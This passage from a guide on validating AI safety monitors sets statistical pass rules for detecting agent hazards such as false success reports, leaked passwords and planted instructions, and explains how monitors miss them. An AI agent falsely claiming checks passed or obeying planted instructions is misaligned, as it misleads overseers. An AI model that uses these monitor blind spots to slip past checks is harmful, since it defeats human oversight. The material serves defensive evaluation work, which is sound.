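Before its first run, the company should write down three limits for each hazard: a minimum recall, a maximum drop in recall when another hazard is present, and a maximum false-alarm rate. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), on research that uses synthetic samples of people, recommends defining groups before validation and basing them on the decision at hand rather than on the data. The limits should likewise depend on how much harm a miss would do, so exposed customer data might need a minimum recall of 0.90, while 0.70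 might be enough for false reports. A team that sets limits after seeing the results will be tempted to put them just below whatever the monitor achieved.

The company should then compare each limit with the confidence interval instead of the single best estimate. A cell passes if its whole interval is on the right side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise the cell is undecided and needs more transcripts. The table applies this rule to the minimal report's invented results for false reports, which are based on 100 matched sets for each companion.

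| Companion | Recall, at least 0.70 | Change, no worse than −10 points | False alarms, at most 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password | 0.50 to 0.69: fails | −34 to −14: fails | 0.01 to 0.07: passes |
| Network access | 0.71 to 0.87: passes | −12 to +4: undecided | 0.03 to 0.12: undecided |
| Deletion | 0.80 to 0.93: passes | −3 to +12: passes | 0.13 to 0.28: fails |

Network access would pass on every measure if the company looked only at the best estimates, which are 0.80, −4 points and 0.06. But a rule based on best estimates is weak, because a true fall of exactly 10 points would pass about half the time.

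The stricter rule requires more transcripts. If network access lowers recall by 4 points, with 9% of false reports lost and 5% gained, the company needs about 300 matched sets for an 80% chance of showing that the fall is smaller than 10 points. Almost no monitor would pass if every cell had to meet this rule. Even if each of the 56 cells had an 80% chance of passing and the results were independent, an acceptable monitor would pass all of them only a few times in a million. A workable rule is to require a pass in the cells that are common in the logs or where a miss would do serious harm, and to require only that no other cell fails.

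### Testing 56 cells at once

Testing many cells will produce some significant results by chance. Even if no hazard affected recall on any other, 56 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 94% chance of producing at least one.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each cell has to reach a level of 0.05 / 56, or about 0.0009. In the formula for the number of matched sets, 3.32 replaces 1.96. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.80, with 12% lost and 2% gained, then takes about 240 sets per pair of hazards instead of 110. For all 28 pairs, the number of mixed transcripts rises from 3,080 to 6,720.

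A company can get nearly the same protection for about half the work by testing in two rounds. It first builds 110 sets for every pair and marks each cell whose recall falls significantly at the uncorrected level. It then builds 240 new sets for each pair with a marked cell. A cell without a real effect has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall in each round, so the first round will mark one or two such cells, and the chance that any of the 56 shows one in both rounds is about 3.5%. A real fall of 10 points still has about an 80% chance of showing up in both rounds, and a collapse of 55 points will almost always do so.

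The second round also corrects the estimate of the worst cell's recall. Suppose true recall is 0.85 in all 56 cells, and each cell contains 110 transcripts. The lowest of the 56 results will average about 0.77 by chance alone. On new transcripts, the same cell would average 0.85. If the company rewrote the monitor's prompt between the two rounds, it would probably credit the new prompt with an eight-point improvement that was due to chance. The company should confirm the worst cell before changing anything, and report the second estimate without combining it with the first.

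Small cells also make a ranking of the worst results unreliable. In *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on misleading cues in text classification, the worst group on one task has only 87 examples. Three training methods tie there at 77.01%, each averaging 67 correct answers over three runs. The 95% interval for 67 correct out of 87 is about 67% to 85%, so the tie is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

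### Cells with very few examples

Some pairs of hazards are so rare or hard to construct that the company will have only about ten examples. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes the three main options for analysing grouped data. Analysing each group separately ignores what the groups have in common, while combining them all ignores their differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's estimate towards the overall mean, and further when the group's data are noisier.

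*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives a formula for this:

pooled estimate = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (Z − μ)

Here Z is the recall measured in the cell, μ is the mean over cells, τ² is the variance of true recall between cells, and σ² is the sampling variance of the cell's own estimate. Suppose the monitor finds 4 of 10 false reports beside a rare companion, and its recall averages 0.88 beside the others. If true recall varies between cells with a standard deviation of 0.10, τ² is 0.01. σ² is 0.4 × 0.6 / 10, or 0.024. The pooled estimate is then 0.74. If the monitor found 44 of 110 instead, the pooled estimate would be 0.49, because the larger sample is much better evidence that recall in this cell is low.

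Pooling makes recall estimates for small cells less noisy, but it can hide a collapse. The formula assumes that true recall in the cells follows a bell curve around the mean, and a collapse doesn't fit that pattern. In the example, pooling raises one cell's estimate from 0.40 to above the 0.70 minimum. The company can use pooled estimates to decide which small cells to enlarge first, but it shouldn't pass a cell on a pooled estimate alone. It should also pool only within a row, since recall on false reports is a poor guide to recall on passwords.

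### Finding the cause of an alarm

Suppose new transcripts confirm that recall on false reports falls from 0.84 beside a harmless step to 0.60 beside a leaked password. The company can look for the cause by checking the labels, length and position, the threshold, and the number of duties, in that order. The early checks take little effort, and a mistake in the labels would make all the later checks unreliable.

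**Labels and scoring.** Someone should read the transcripts in which the monitor stopped catching the false report once the password appeared. For example, the step that prints the configuration file may also run a command that validates it. The agent has then run a check, so "All checks passed" is no longer plainly false. If such cases explain the drop, the company should fix the transcripts and repeat the test, because it can't yet conclude anything about the monitor from the result.

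Running a few unrelated monitors on the same transcripts also helps. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues compared five classifiers of very different sizes and found that all five did poorly on the same three of seven hazard categories, with F1 between 0.29 and 0.42. They argue that the cause is how those categories are defined, not model capacity. If every monitor misses the same false reports, the company should reread its definition of a false report before it replaces any of the monitors.

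The software that reads the monitor's answers can fail too. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor built on Qwen3.6 that scored an AUC of 0.500 on split requests, the same as guessing. The model ran out of space while reasoning, before it reached the score, so the software recorded the lowest score every time. With reasoning switched off, AUC was 0.967. They suggest checking for this by counting how many different scores a monitor produces, which needs no labels. The faulty run produced 10 and the correct run produced 303.

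**Length and position.** The harmless step already controls for length and position. If the alarm had come from real logs or from a comparison with shorter transcripts, the company would need to add that control. If recall is as low beside the harmless step as beside the password, the monitor has trouble with long transcripts or late passages. The company could then give it shorter transcripts, while keeping the evidence for hazards such as false reports in one piece. Separate passes over the full transcript would probably not help much.

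The next step is to compare the monitor's AUC for false reports with and without the password. If the AUC is about the same, a lower threshold should recover most of the missed reports.

A threshold problem can greatly reduce recall. Pramod and colleagues ran the same instructions on Gemma 4 and on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, though they tested Haiku on only a quarter of the transcripts. On split requests, AUC was 0.953 for Gemma and 0.946 for Haiku, but recall within a false-alarm limit of 10% was 95% for Gemma and 55% for Haiku. Haiku gave each message a single whole-number score from 1 to 10. A threshold of 9 flagged more than 14% of the harmless transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none, so the only threshold within the limit was far stricter than the limit required. Gemma's scores were averages of five answers, which allowed finer thresholds. A company that saw only the recall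 figures might have rejected Haiku as a much worse judge of harm.

If AUC has fallen, adjusting the threshold can't repair the monitor, but changing its prompt might. The Gemma monitor that failed on planted instructions reached an AUC of 0.985 when prompted to judge the agent's latest action and use the rest of the conversation only as context. With this prompt, its AUC on split requests fell by less than 0.01.

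Finally, to test whether the number of duties matters, the company reruns the same transcripts and asks only about false reports. It also checks that false alarms don't rise along with recall. If recall on the transcripts that also contain the password returns to nearly 0.84, a separate pass for false reports would fix the problem. An answer format that scores each hazard separately might also fix it.

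If recall stays near 0.60, the password itself is interfering with detection, and the monitor probably needs training examples that contain both hazards. The company could also weight training towards the worst pairs, as Sagawa and colleagues did with their groups. It would then need to test the monitor on new transcripts, because their worst-group method looked perfect on its training examples even in cases where it made no difference on new ones.

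### When to repeat the test

A monitor's pass applies only to the model, instructions and list of hazards used in the test. Changing any of these can shift the score in a single cell by a large amount.

Given the same instructions, a larger model can do better than a smaller one on one hazard and worse on another. In the nine-model comparison by Pramod and colleagues, the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B, had the best AUC on planted instructions with the conversation-reading design, at 0.71. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.61. On split requests, the small model scored 0.94 and the large one 0.96. A company that tested only split requests before upgrading from the small model to the large one would have seen an improvement and missed the decline on planted instructions.

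Small changes to a prompt can affect detection as much as a new model. Another monitor read the user's requests and the material returned by the agent's tools, and estimated the probability of harm. Adding the agent's messages to its input and asking about the agent's latest action raised AUC on planted instructions from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6. On split requests, the same change lowered Gemma's AUC from 0.95 to 0.91. An edit meant to improve detection of one hazard can worsen detection of another, so the company has to rerun the whole table, not only the cell it was trying to improve.

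Adding a ninth hazard creates 16 new cells, since the new hazard can be either the one to find or the companion. It can also affect results in the original 56, because the monitor now has a longer list to read and another label it may assign in place of the others. Merging two hazards or rewording a definition also calls for repeating the test and checking that the old labels still fit.

Repeating the test costs much less than running it the first time because the company can reuse its matched sets and pay only for running the monitor. Over time, though, people will adjust the prompt in response to failures on these particular transcripts, and the results will overstate how well the monitor works on other transcripts. The company should therefore set aside some matched sets, use them only to confirm a version it intends to deploy, and replace them once their results have influenced a change.
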